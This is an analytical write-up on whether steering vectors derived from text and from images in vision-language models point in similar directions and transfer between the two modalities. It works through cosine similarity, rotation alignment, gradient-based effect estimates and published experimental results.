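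All activations share a large component that puts them in a narrow cone, so ordinary cosines can hide this separation. In UniAR's middle layers, the average cosine is 0.75 between two random text activations and 0.74 between two random image activations, not much higher than the 0.65 between a text activation and an image activation. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, although their second coordinates are opposites. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0), changes the cosine to −1.

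This subtraction is called centring. When Zeng and colleagues scaled all activations in UniAR to the same length and subtracted the midpoint between the text mean and the image mean, the average cosine fell to about 0.17 within each modality and −0.17 between them. Subtracting the midpoint puts the two groups on opposite sides of zero, so we would expect a negative cosine between them whenever there is a gap, even if text and images don't represent opposite things.

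Centring leaves steering vectors unchanged, so the low cosines between text and image vectors are not a side effect of the cone.

The gap between text and image vectors is best known from CLIP, a pair of encoders trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. Researchers still don't agree on its cause. According to *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026), Liang and colleagues traced it to the two kinds of vectors occupying separate cones before training, which training fails to merge, but later experiments suggested that the starting conditions aren't the cause.

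*Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) found that in paired encoders like CLIP, a difference in means explains most of the separation between text and images, but each modality also has information of its own in separate directions. If the same is true inside a VLM, a text vector for happiness would combine a component shared with images and a component found only in text. If the text and image vectors both have length 1, share a component of length 0.5, and are otherwise orthogonal, their cosine is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so two vectors can share a substantial component even when their cosine is low.

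### Different stories and different pictures

Even within one modality, vectors for the same emotion depend on the examples used to compute them. Xing and colleagues found cosine similarities of 0.60 to 0.71 between vectors from different story collections, and 0.30 to 0.68 between vectors from different image collections. The lowest, 0.30, was between vectors from AffectNet faces and generated scenes in Ministral-3. Smiling faces and cheerful landscapes can therefore give vectors about as different as those from text and images.

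Orientation has the same problem as emotion. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) trained linear classifiers to detect orientation in each of two sets of images. The cosine between the resulting directions was at most 0.20 in every model.

We can estimate how much of the difference between text and image vectors comes from the particular collections. In Qwen3-VL, the average cosine is 0.67 between story collections, 0.53 between image collections and 0.26 between stories and images. Suppose each vector is the sum of a direction common to its modality and a component specific to its collection, and that the specific components are unrelated to each other. The cosine between the two common directions is then

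$$\frac{0.26}{\sqrt{0.67 \times 0.53}} \approx 0.4.$$

Averaging over many more collections would therefore raise the cosine from about 0.26 to 0.4, still far from 1. This estimate is rough. For instance, it may be too low because two of the story collections come from the same prompts, so their vectors may agree for reasons unrelated to emotion. Still, the choice of stories and pictures probably explains only part of the difference.

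Ambiguous photographs seem to contribute as well. Xing and colleagues ranked the 15 distances between pairs of the six emotions in each collection. In Qwen3-VL, the ranking from AffectNet correlated at 0.61 with the ranking from stories. When they kept only photographs whose emotion Qwen3-VL had recognised, the correlation rose to 0.86, compared with 0.64 for random subsets of the same size. It also rose in InternVL3.5, from 0.60 to 0.77, but not in Ministral-3. Qwen3-VL made the selection for all three models, so the photographs it kept may not have been the clearest ones for Ministral-3.

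### Extraction, noise and depth

Zeng and colleagues' text vectors include information about the particular word they come from, which could make them less similar to the image vectors. But this word-specific information can't be the main cause in general, because Xing and colleagues average over many tokens for both text and images and still get cosines of only 0.15 to 0.31 between the two.

Averaging over image tokens can shorten a vector without changing its direction. This happens if, for example, a smile changes only the tokens around the mouth and the rest stay the same. The direction does change if an edit has side effects elsewhere, such as brighter lighting. Left versus right is a special case because averaging removes most of the information about position.

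Noise in the vectors also lowers their cosine, but usually not by much. We can estimate the effect from the split-half cosine $r$, which compares vectors computed from two halves of the examples. If the errors in the two halves are independent, the cosine between the vector from all the examples and the noise-free vector is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2r}{1+r}}.$$

Nearly all the vectors of Zeng and colleagues have $r$ of at least 0.91, which gives 0.98 or more. The lowest $r$ among the weak image-derived vectors in Emu3.5 and Liquid is 0.45, which gives 0.79. Even if Liquid's image-derived emotion vector had this $r$, removing the noise would raise its cosine with the text vector only from 0.02 to about 0.03. Noise therefore can't explain why the two vectors are almost perpendicular. Noise should affect the vectors of Xing and colleagues even less, because they mostly used more than a thousand examples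 per emotion.

Text and images may also be at different stages of processing in the same layer. For example, Shanbhag and colleagues found that PaliGemma-3B's text activations change sharply at layer 7, while its image activations hardly change there.

This pattern is less clear in the three VLMs that Xing and colleagues studied. The relationships among the six emotions were almost the same at every depth when the vectors came from stories, but changed between ranges of layers when they came from AffectNet images. The two results are hard to compare because one measures how much activations change and the other measures how emotions relate to each other. A direct test would compare text vectors from each layer with image vectors from every other layer. If the highest cosine similarities were between different layers, processing stage would be part of the explanation.

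### Can a rotation match the two sets?

Text and image vectors could have a low cosine because the model arranges the emotions in the same way in both modalities but rotates the whole arrangement. Imagine two maps of the same six towns, drawn with north in different directions. We could turn one map until five of the towns lined up, then check whether the sixth was in the right place. Xing and colleagues do the same with emotion vectors, in a test called held-out alignment:

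1. Leave out one emotion, such as fear. This leaves five text vectors and five image vectors.
2. Subtract the mean of the five text vectors from each of them, and do the same for the image vectors.
3. Find the rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, that brings the text vectors as close as possible to the matching image vectors.
4. Apply the same rotation to the text vector for fear, and measure its cosine with the image vector for fear.
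5. Repeat this for each of the six emotions and average the results.

If the rows of $V$ and $W$ are the five text vectors and the five image vectors after step 2, the third step chooses

$$R = \arg\min_{R^\top R = I} \lVert VR - W \rVert_F.$$

The condition $R^\top R = I$ preserves all lengths and angles, and the subscript $F$ means that the distance is the square root of the sum of squared differences. Five pairs of vectors can't determine a rotation in 4,096 dimensions, so many rotations fit equally well. Xing and colleagues choose the one that changes the other directions as little as possible.

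For AffectNet and the two generated collections, the average cosine for the held-out emotion ranged from 0.29 to 0.53. The rotation increased the cosine in all 27 comparisons, for example from 0.27 to 0.53 for one set of stories and the generated portraits in Qwen3-VL.

To check whether these gains depended on matching the right emotions, Xing and colleagues shuffled the emotion labels 500 times and repeated the procedure. All 27 original results were more than two standard deviations above the shuffled average. The text and image vectors must therefore share some of the relationships among the emotions.

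The held-out emotion isn't completely separate from the fit. Xing and colleagues subtract the mean over all six emotions when they first compute the vectors, so each vector contains some information about the emotion they later leave out. But the same is true of the shuffled versions, so this can't explain why the correct labels did better.

RAF-DB gave much weaker results. The held-out cosines were only 0.08 to 0.21, and four of the nine comparisons passed the shuffling test. In eight of the nine, the vectors were less similar with the rotation than without it. In the RAF-DB vectors, disgust is closer to happiness and fear is closer to anger, whereas in the other collections disgust is more often near anger and fear near surprise. A rotation can't correct this because it doesn't change the distances between emotions. RAF-DB also matched the other image collections less well than most of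 them matched each other, so the problem isn't specific to comparing text with images.

### Why fitting all six emotions proves little

When Xing and colleagues fitted the rotation to all six emotions and tested it on the same six, the cosines rose to between 0.89 and 0.98. Replacing the image vectors with random ones still gave a cosine of 0.86, so the high cosines are weak evidence that text and images agree. When they tested the rotation on emotions left out of the fitting, the random vectors scored 0.00.

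The random vectors do so well because a rotation in 4,096 dimensions can map any six perpendicular vectors exactly onto any other six of the same lengths. Random vectors in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and the emotion vectors are close enough to perpendicular for the fit to be good. Testing the rotation on an emotion left out of the fit avoids this problem.

Other measures of similarity can mislead in the same way. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that many similarity scores are too high when the vectors have many more dimensions than there are examples, even if the two sets of vectors are unrelated. They recommend comparing each score with the scores obtained after shuffling which examples are paired.

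Xing and colleagues also compared the AffectNet vectors with one set of story vectors in Qwen3-VL. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similar the relationships within two sets of vectors are, and report a score of 0.93 out of a maximum of 1. But six random vectors would score about 0.86 against the same story vectors, judging by how the story vectors are spread over their main directions. The 0.93 is therefore much weaker evidence than it appears, and the held-out results are a better guide.

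### Do text and images organise concepts differently?

An exact match by rotation may be impossible for vision and language in general. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* that the two have different similarity structures, meaning that concepts close together in one can be far apart in the other. A rotation preserves the angles between vectors, so if "cat" and "dog" had a cosine of 0.8 in text and 0.5 in images, no rotation could match both words to their images.

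Gideoni and colleagues compared photographs with their captions, using separate encoders for images and text. The cosine similarity between two street scenes was 0.96 for the photographs but only 0.44 for the captions. Two captions describing a small bird on a branch had a similarity of 0.97, while their photographs had −0.06. Across the dataset, the typical difference between image and caption cosines was 3.3 times the difference between cosines from two text models. The difference between two image models was only 1.3 times that between the two text models.

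However, the same measure gave a factor of 11.2 between CLIP's text encoder and another text model, so two text models can differ more on this measure than vision and language do. A likely reason is that CLIP's vectors lie in a narrow cone, which raises all the cosine similarities between them. Repeating the comparison after centring the vectors would show how much of the factor of 3.3 comes from real differences between vision and language.

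They also tested analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman". Any exact linear mapping would preserve these, even one that stretches as well as rotates. They calculated "queen" minus "king" plus "man" and checked whether "woman" was among the ten closest concepts. Text models succeeded on more than 75% of the analogies, and image models on less than 45%. Some failures may come from the choice of concepts, since five to ten photographs can't represent a country very well.

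These experiments used separate encoders and CLIP rather than activations inside a VLM, where training on images and text together may bring text and image vectors closer. They are also evidence only against an exact match, so the vectors could still partly match. Xing and colleagues found a held-out cosine of 0.29 to 0.53, which is far from exact, so their results are compatible with real differences between text and images.

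In a larger comparison of separate vision and language models, Gröger and colleagues found that, after correcting for chance, the models still agreed on which examples are close neighbours, but not on the distances between them. You, Jang and colleagues (2026) extended this beyond close neighbours in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* They linked all the examples in each model into the shortest possible network and counted the links the networks shared. The networks agreed more than chance would predict, but the agreement was much weaker when the links also had to match in length.

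Emotion vectors may follow the same pattern. In vectors from stories and from most of the image collections, fear tends to be near surprise and disgust near anger. This similarity helps a rotation fitted on five emotions predict the approximate direction of the sixth. But if the exact distances between emotions differ between text and images, even the best rotation will leave the text and image vectors pointing in somewhat different directions.

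## Does low cosine similarity mean that transfer will fail?

Transfer can succeed even when cosine similarity is low. Only part of a steering vector affects the answer, and two vectors can share that part while differing in almost everything else. Two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.25 can have equal effects, or one can have an effect while the other has none. In experiments, cosine similarity predicts transfer well in one model and poorly in others.

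### How two different directions can have the same effect

Suppose we measure one number in the model's output, such as the log-probability of "happy". Let $g$ be its gradient, the direction in activation space that raises this number fastest. The length of $g$ tells us how fast. For a small injection of $\alpha v$, the number changes by

$$\Delta \approx \alpha\,(g \cdot v).$$

This is the first-order approximation, which treats the rest of the network as linear. If we add $v$ at every image token, $g$ is the sum of the gradients at those tokens.

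Only the component of $v$ along $g$ matters here. Take three coordinates, with the first along $g$ and the other two perpendicular to it, and let the two vectors be

$$u_{\text{text}} = (0.5,\ 0.87,\ 0), \qquad u_{\text{image}} = (0.5,\ 0,\ 0.87).$$

The text and image vectors both have length 1. They share a first coordinate of 0.5, while the second coordinate is nonzero only in the text vector and the third only in the image vector. Their cosine is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If $g$ points along the first coordinate with length 4, and $\alpha$ is 2, each vector raises the log-probability by 2 × 4 × 0.5 = 4, even though the vectors are 76 degrees apart.

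Now let the text vector be (0, 0.5, 0.87) and the image vector (0.87, 0.5, 0). The cosine is still 0.25, but the shared part lies along the second coordinate, which doesn't affect the answer. The image vector raises the log-probability by about 7, while the text vector doesn't change it.

More generally, if the first vector has a cosine of $a$ with $g$ and the two vectors have a cosine of $c$ with each other, the second vector's cosine with $g$ must lie between

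$$ac - \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-c^2)} \quad\text{and}\quad ac + \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-c^2)}.$$

With $a$ = 0.5 and $c$ = 0.25, this range runs from −0.71 to 0.96, so the second vector could be nearly twice as effective as the first or push strongly the other way. With $c$ = 0.99, the range is only 0.37 to 0.62. We can therefore infer from a very high cosine that the effects will be similar, but we can infer very little from a low one.

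The shared part can also be much smaller than 0.5. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically has a component of about 0.016 along $g$. Two vectors with components of 0.1 along $g$ would each be about six times as effective as a typical random vector, but the shared part would add only 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 to their cosine. Two vectors can therefore have equal and substantial effects even when their cosine looks like chance.

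### Evidence from text-only models

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) extends this argument to the whole output by replacing $g$ with a matrix that has one row for each word in the vocabulary. Adding any direction that this matrix maps to zero leaves every word's score unchanged, to first order. There may be no direction that the matrix maps exactly to zero, because a vocabulary usually has far more words than the residual stream has dimensions. But the argument always applies to a single answer, because 4,095 of the 4,096 dimensions are perpendicular to $g$.

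They also compared two ways of computing a vector for traits such as politeness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B: the usual mean difference, and the direction along which the activations vary most. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but their effects on the text always differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the effects would also be similar if neither vector changed the text much.

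*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) is a better test because it measures how well each vector steers. Braun built vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat from seven types of prompt. The seven vectors for a behaviour pointed in different directions but performed similarly overall, and behaviours that were easy to steer with one type of prompt tended to be easy with the others.

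### Where the approximation breaks down

The first-order formula holds only for small injections. The next term depends on the curvature of the output, given by a matrix $H$ of second derivatives:

$$\Delta \approx \alpha\,(g \cdot v) + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2\, v^\top H v.$$

The neglected terms grow with the square of the injection's length, as *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) points out. An injection half as long as a typical activation, the strength Xing and colleagues used in their main tests, isn't small. Their results for image-derived vectors in Qwen3-VL on RAF-DB show both where the approximation works and where it fails:

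| Strength | Emotion vector | Random vector |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −4.94 | +0.21 |
| −0.1 | −1.60 | +0.01 |
| +0.1 | +1.85 | +0.01 |
| +0.5 | +5.34 | +0.25 |

The figures are changes in the log-probability of the injected emotion. The emotion vectors' effect changes sign when the strength does, as a first-order effect must. The random vectors' effect has the same sign at positive and negative strengths, and it becomes roughly 25 times as large when the strength increases fivefold. The squared term predicts both results, although the smaller figures are heavily rounded.

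For the emotion vectors, increasing the strength fivefold only triples the effect. The later layers must respond less than proportionally, because the shortfall is similar for positive and negative steering, and log-probability has no lower limit that could restrict negative steering. The upper limit on log-probability could explain part of the shortfall for positive steering.

This saturation can make two vectors look more alike than they are. If doubling the component along $g$ adds only a little to the effect, a vector with a much smaller component can work almost as well as a better one. It is therefore fairer to compare the vectors at small strengths.

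A cosine near 1 also doesn't guarantee the same behaviour, because the output curves more along some directions than others. In text models, *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) removed a small component from each steering vector, along the directions where the output curves most. The cosine with the original vector stayed above 0.974, but the curvature along the vector fell by a median factor of 4 and a maximum of 12.

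### Does the shared part do the steering?

Xing and colleagues tested this by splitting emotion vectors into a shared part and a remainder. They first ran Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Ministral-3 on the same photographs and used the activations to rotate the three models' activation spaces into common coordinates. They then averaged the vectors for each of six emotions over the three models and seven collections of stories and images. The differences among the six averages span at most five dimensions, and they call this space the shared emotion subspace.

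Next, they took Qwen3-VL's image-derived vectors from AffectNet and split each one into its projection onto this subspace and a perpendicular remainder. They injected each part separately at the image tokens:

| Injected vector | Injected emotion | Other five |
|---|---|---|
| Original | +4.96 | −1.43 |
| Projection, at its own length | +5.14 | −1.47 |
| Remainder, at its own length | +0.68 | −0.14 |
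| Projection, scaled to length 1 | +5.39 | −1.62 |
| Remainder, scaled to length 1 | +1.00 | −0.14 |
| Random vector outside the subspace | +0.19 | +0.22 |

The original vectors have an average cosine of 0.77 with their projections, so the remainder is about $\sqrt{1 - 0.77^2}$ = 0.64 times as long as the original vector. It makes up about 41% of the squared length but produces only 14% of the effect. This effect is still specific to the emotion, because it nearly disappeared when Xing and colleagues assigned the remainders to the wrong emotions.

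The table also shows that the effect saturates. Scaling the projection up to length 1 makes it about 30% longer but increases its effect by only 5%.

The vectors used to test the subspace are also one of the 21 sets in the average, which inflates their similarity to it. But if all 21 sets were unrelated, each vector would have a cosine of only about $1/\sqrt{21}$ = 0.22 with the average, far below the measured 0.77.

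A larger gap is that Xing and colleagues split only image-derived vectors. They found that the effective part of those vectors lies mostly in a subspace that text helped to define, but text-derived vectors may not steer images through the same part. Splitting Qwen3-VL's text-derived vectors in the same way would test this directly.

### Can vectors share a subspace and still have a low cosine?

The cosine between a vector and its projection onto the shared subspace averages 0.57 to 0.64 across all the story and image collections, depending on the model and the photographs used for alignment. These values may seem inconsistent with the cosine of about 0.25 between text and image vectors.

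The arithmetic works, however. Suppose each vector has a cosine of 0.6 with the subspace. Its part inside has length 0.6 and its part outside has length 0.8. If the outside parts are unrelated, they add nothing to the cosine, which is then

$$0.6 \times 0.6 \times \cos\theta = 0.36\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two inside parts. Even if these point in exactly the same direction, the cosine is only 0.36. A value of 0.25 requires $\cos\theta$ to be about 0.7, an angle of 46 degrees. The inside parts can therefore be quite similar while the full vectors look almost unrelated.

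Xing and colleagues also report that modality accounts for less than 1% of the variation among the emotion vectors. This figure is weak evidence of how similar the text and image vectors are, because it measures only a shift common to all six emotions, and subtracting the mean over the six emotions had already removed nearly all of that shift. The differences that lower the cosine vary from emotion to emotion, so they are counted in another category, which accounts for more than half of the variation.

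### Averaging should strengthen the shared part

If two vectors share the part that steers, averaging them should help, because the shared parts add up while the unrelated parts partly cancel. For two vectors of length 1 with equal components along $g$ and a cosine of $c$, averaging and rescaling to length 1 multiplies the component along $g$ by

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+c}}.$$

For $c$ = 0.25, that is a gain of 26%.

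Results from Gemma-3-12B, which Xing and colleagues didn't use to build the averages, fit this prediction. The researchers mapped the averaged vectors into Gemma and injected them at a strength of only 0.1. These vectors had a cosine of 0.63 with Gemma's own image-derived vectors and raised the injected emotion by 3.59, almost as much as Gemma's own vectors did (3.66). Vectors mapped from a single model had higher cosines, 0.70 to 0.75, but raised the emotion by only 2.66 to 2.90.

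Zeng and colleagues found no such benefit when they averaged text-derived and image-derived vectors to steer generated text. On their scale from 0 to 1, the equal-weight average scored 0.55, the text-derived vectors 0.56, and the image-derived vectors 0.47. But their measure may not be sensitive enough to detect a modest gain. Mixing a text-derived vector equally with a random one should cut its component along $g$ by 29%, yet their random mixture still scored 0.50.

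### Does cosine predict transfer in practice?

The derivation shows what is possible, but vectors with higher cosines might still transfer better on average. Zeng and colleagues tested this by comparing cosine with recovery for seven concepts at three depths. They left out left–right because it hardly steered. The table gives the rank correlation, which is 1 if concepts with higher cosines always have higher recovery and 0 if there is no such tendency or its reverse.

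| Model | Text to images | Images to text |
|---|---|---|
| UniAR | 0.76 | 0.17 |
| Emu3.5 | −0.27 | 0.47 |
| Liquid | −0.12 | 0.69 |

For all three models together, with recovery averaged over both directions, the correlation is 0.38.

Cosine similarity predicts transfer into images well in UniAR but not in the other two models. The UniAR result is less certain than its p-value (below 0.001) suggests, because the 21 points are seven concepts measured at three depths, and the same concept tends to give similar results at each depth. With seven independent points, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level.

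Zeng and colleagues note that, in each model, cosine correlates with recovery in the direction where the native vectors steer well. The weak image-derived vectors in Emu3.5 and Liquid can produce a negative correlation on images, because a poor vector points the wrong way, which lowers the cosine, but also raises recovery.

We can avoid this problem by using the text-derived vector's score without dividing it. The correlations for transfer into images are then 0.80 in UniAR, 0.42 in Emu3.5 and 0.32 in Liquid, though the last two could be due to chance. For transfer into text, the same change lowers Emu3.5's correlation from 0.47 to 0.04 and Liquid's from 0.69 to 0.35. Only the UniAR result for images is supported by both measures.

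### Near-zero cosines with high recovery

Some vectors have almost no cosine similarity and still appear to transfer well. These examples are from the middle layers:

| Model | Concept | Cosine | Recovery on images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid | Emotion | 0.02 | 1.03 |
| Liquid | Size | −0.01 | 1.34 |
| Emu3.5 | Depth | −0.01 | 1.35 |
| UniAR | Size | −0.02 | 0.73 |
| UniAR | Depth | 0.03 | 0.85 |

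The two Liquid examples are weak evidence, even though they look striking. The image-derived emotion vector is noisy, and the visual-similarity test showed no sign that size steering worked in Liquid.

Depth in UniAR is a better example, because both vectors are stable and the visual-similarity test confirmed the text-derived vector's effect. The cosine between them is 0.03, only two standard deviations from zero, but the text-derived vector recovered 85% of the effect.

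However, recovery allows text-derived vectors to be applied at greater strength than image-derived ones. To first order, a text-derived vector at maximum strength can match the image-derived vector's effect with only two-thirds of its component along $g$ in UniAR, and only one-third in Liquid. Xing and colleagues compared their vectors at equal strength, so their results for emotion don't have this problem.

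### A zero cosine between two models

A cosine of zero does coincide with failure in transfer from Ministral-3 to Qwen3-VL. The two models have residual streams of the same width but use unrelated coordinates. Their vectors for the same emotion have a cosine of 0.00, and Ministral-3's vectors do almost nothing in Qwen3-VL.

Xing and colleagues then ran both models on the same 3,000 photographs and found the rotation that best matched the two sets of activations. They did this once with neutral faces and once with ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Neither fit used the emotion vectors. They then rotated the other model's emotion vectors and injected them into Qwen3-VL's image tokens. The cosines in the table compare the other model's text-derived vectors with Qwen3-VL's text-derived vectors, and do the same for the image-derived vectors.

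| Source of the vector | Rotation fitted on | Cosine | Injected emotion | Other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3, images | No rotation | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.18 |
| Ministral-3, images | Neutral faces | 0.70 | +4.11 | −0.77 |
| Ministral-3, images | ImageNet | 0.47 | +3.33 | −0.45 |
| Ministral-3, text | No rotation | 0.00 | +0.16 | +0.19 |
| Ministral-3, text | Neutral faces | 0.21 | +2.83 | −0.45 |
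| Ministral-3, text | ImageNet | 0.29 | +3.01 | −0.47 |
| InternVL3.5, text | No rotation | 0.93 | +4.45 | −0.96 |
| InternVL3.5, text | Neutral faces | 0.27 | +3.13 | −0.51 |

A random rotation of Ministral-3's image-derived vectors had almost no effect (+0.02), so the match between the two models' coordinates is what matters.

The text-derived vectors give the clearest evidence that transfer can work despite a low cosine. After the rotation, Ministral-3's vectors had cosines of only 0.21 and 0.29 with Qwen3-VL's, but they raised the injected emotion's score by about 3, making the word roughly 20 times more likely. The cosine is also low when two models use unrelated coordinates, but in that case even the part of the vector that steers doesn't line up. The rotation lines up enough of that part to have a large effect, although the overall cosine stays low.

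The last two rows show the same thing in reverse. InternVL3.5 has a Qwen3-based backbone, and its text-derived vectors already pointed in nearly the same directions as Qwen3-VL's, so rotating them was unnecessary. Rotation cut the cosine from 0.93 to 0.27, but the effect fell by only 30%.

A likely explanation is that the rotation was fitted only on images. It can match the directions along which image activations vary, but image data provide little information about directions that matter only in text. Most of a text-derived vector could therefore point the wrong way after rotation, while the part that affects images is largely preserved. If so, this is indirect evidence that text-derived vectors steer images mainly through a part they share with images, which is the missing half of the subspace test. But saturation may hide some of the loss, so the effect of the rotation should also be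 measured at small strengths.

A higher cosine doesn't always mean a larger effect, either. Fitting on neutral faces raised the cosine between InternVL3.5's and Qwen3-VL's image-derived vectors from 0.71 to 0.83, but the effect fell slightly, from 4.83 to 4.46.

### What we can conclude from a low cosine

A low cosine does mean that we can't use one vector in place of the other for every purpose. For example, a text-derived vector could steer well but be poor at detecting happy images. Suppose we detect them by measuring how far their activations lie along that vector. If its cosine with the image-derived vector is 0.25, the average happy and sad images are only a quarter as far apart along it as along the image-derived vector.

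The same is true of removing a concept. In the first worked example, removing the text direction from the image vector leaves 0.5 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.375 along $g$, or 75% of the original effect. So if researchers removed text-derived emotion directions from the image tokens and the model still recognised emotions, they couldn't conclude that those directions play no part in steering.

Two vectors with equal effects on "happy" may still have different side effects on other words, because each output has its own gradient. In the example, most of each vector's length is perpendicular to $g$, and that part could change the writing style or the description of the background. Testing this would require injecting each vector at the strength that gives the same change in emotion, then comparing the model's answers to unrelated questions.

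A low cosine doesn't show that the model lacks a shared concept or that transfer will fail, and it is hard to interpret without the cosines for other concepts. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) built each emotion vector in a speech model twice, from separate groups of speakers. The two "angry" vectors had a cosine of 0.65, but "angry" and "surprised" vectors from separate groups had a cosine of 0.60, almost as high. The cosine between the two "sad" vectors was 0.58 higher than the cosine between "sad" and the nearest other emotion. Steering worked for emotions with a wide gap and tended to fail for those with a narrow one. A cosine of 0.25 with the right concept and −0.05 with the others may therefore be more encouraging than 0.65 with the right concept and 0.60 with a wrong one.

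Estimating $g \cdot v$ directly is a better way than cosine similarity to predict whether a text-derived vector will work on images. Standard software can calculate the gradient of an answer's log-probability at the image tokens with one backward pass per photograph. The dot product of this gradient with each vector predicts the effect of a small injection. Averaging the dot products over a few hundred photographs would show whether the text-derived vector has a useful component along $g$.

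Injecting the vector is still the definitive test. Testing it at several strengths, including small positive and negative ones, would separate the first-order effect from curvature and saturation. If the vector fails on text as well as on images, the examples used to build it may be the problem. Braun found that vectors are more reliable when the pairs they are built from point in similar directions, so low agreement among the pairs would suggest the vector is poor, whatever its cosine similarity with the image-derived one.
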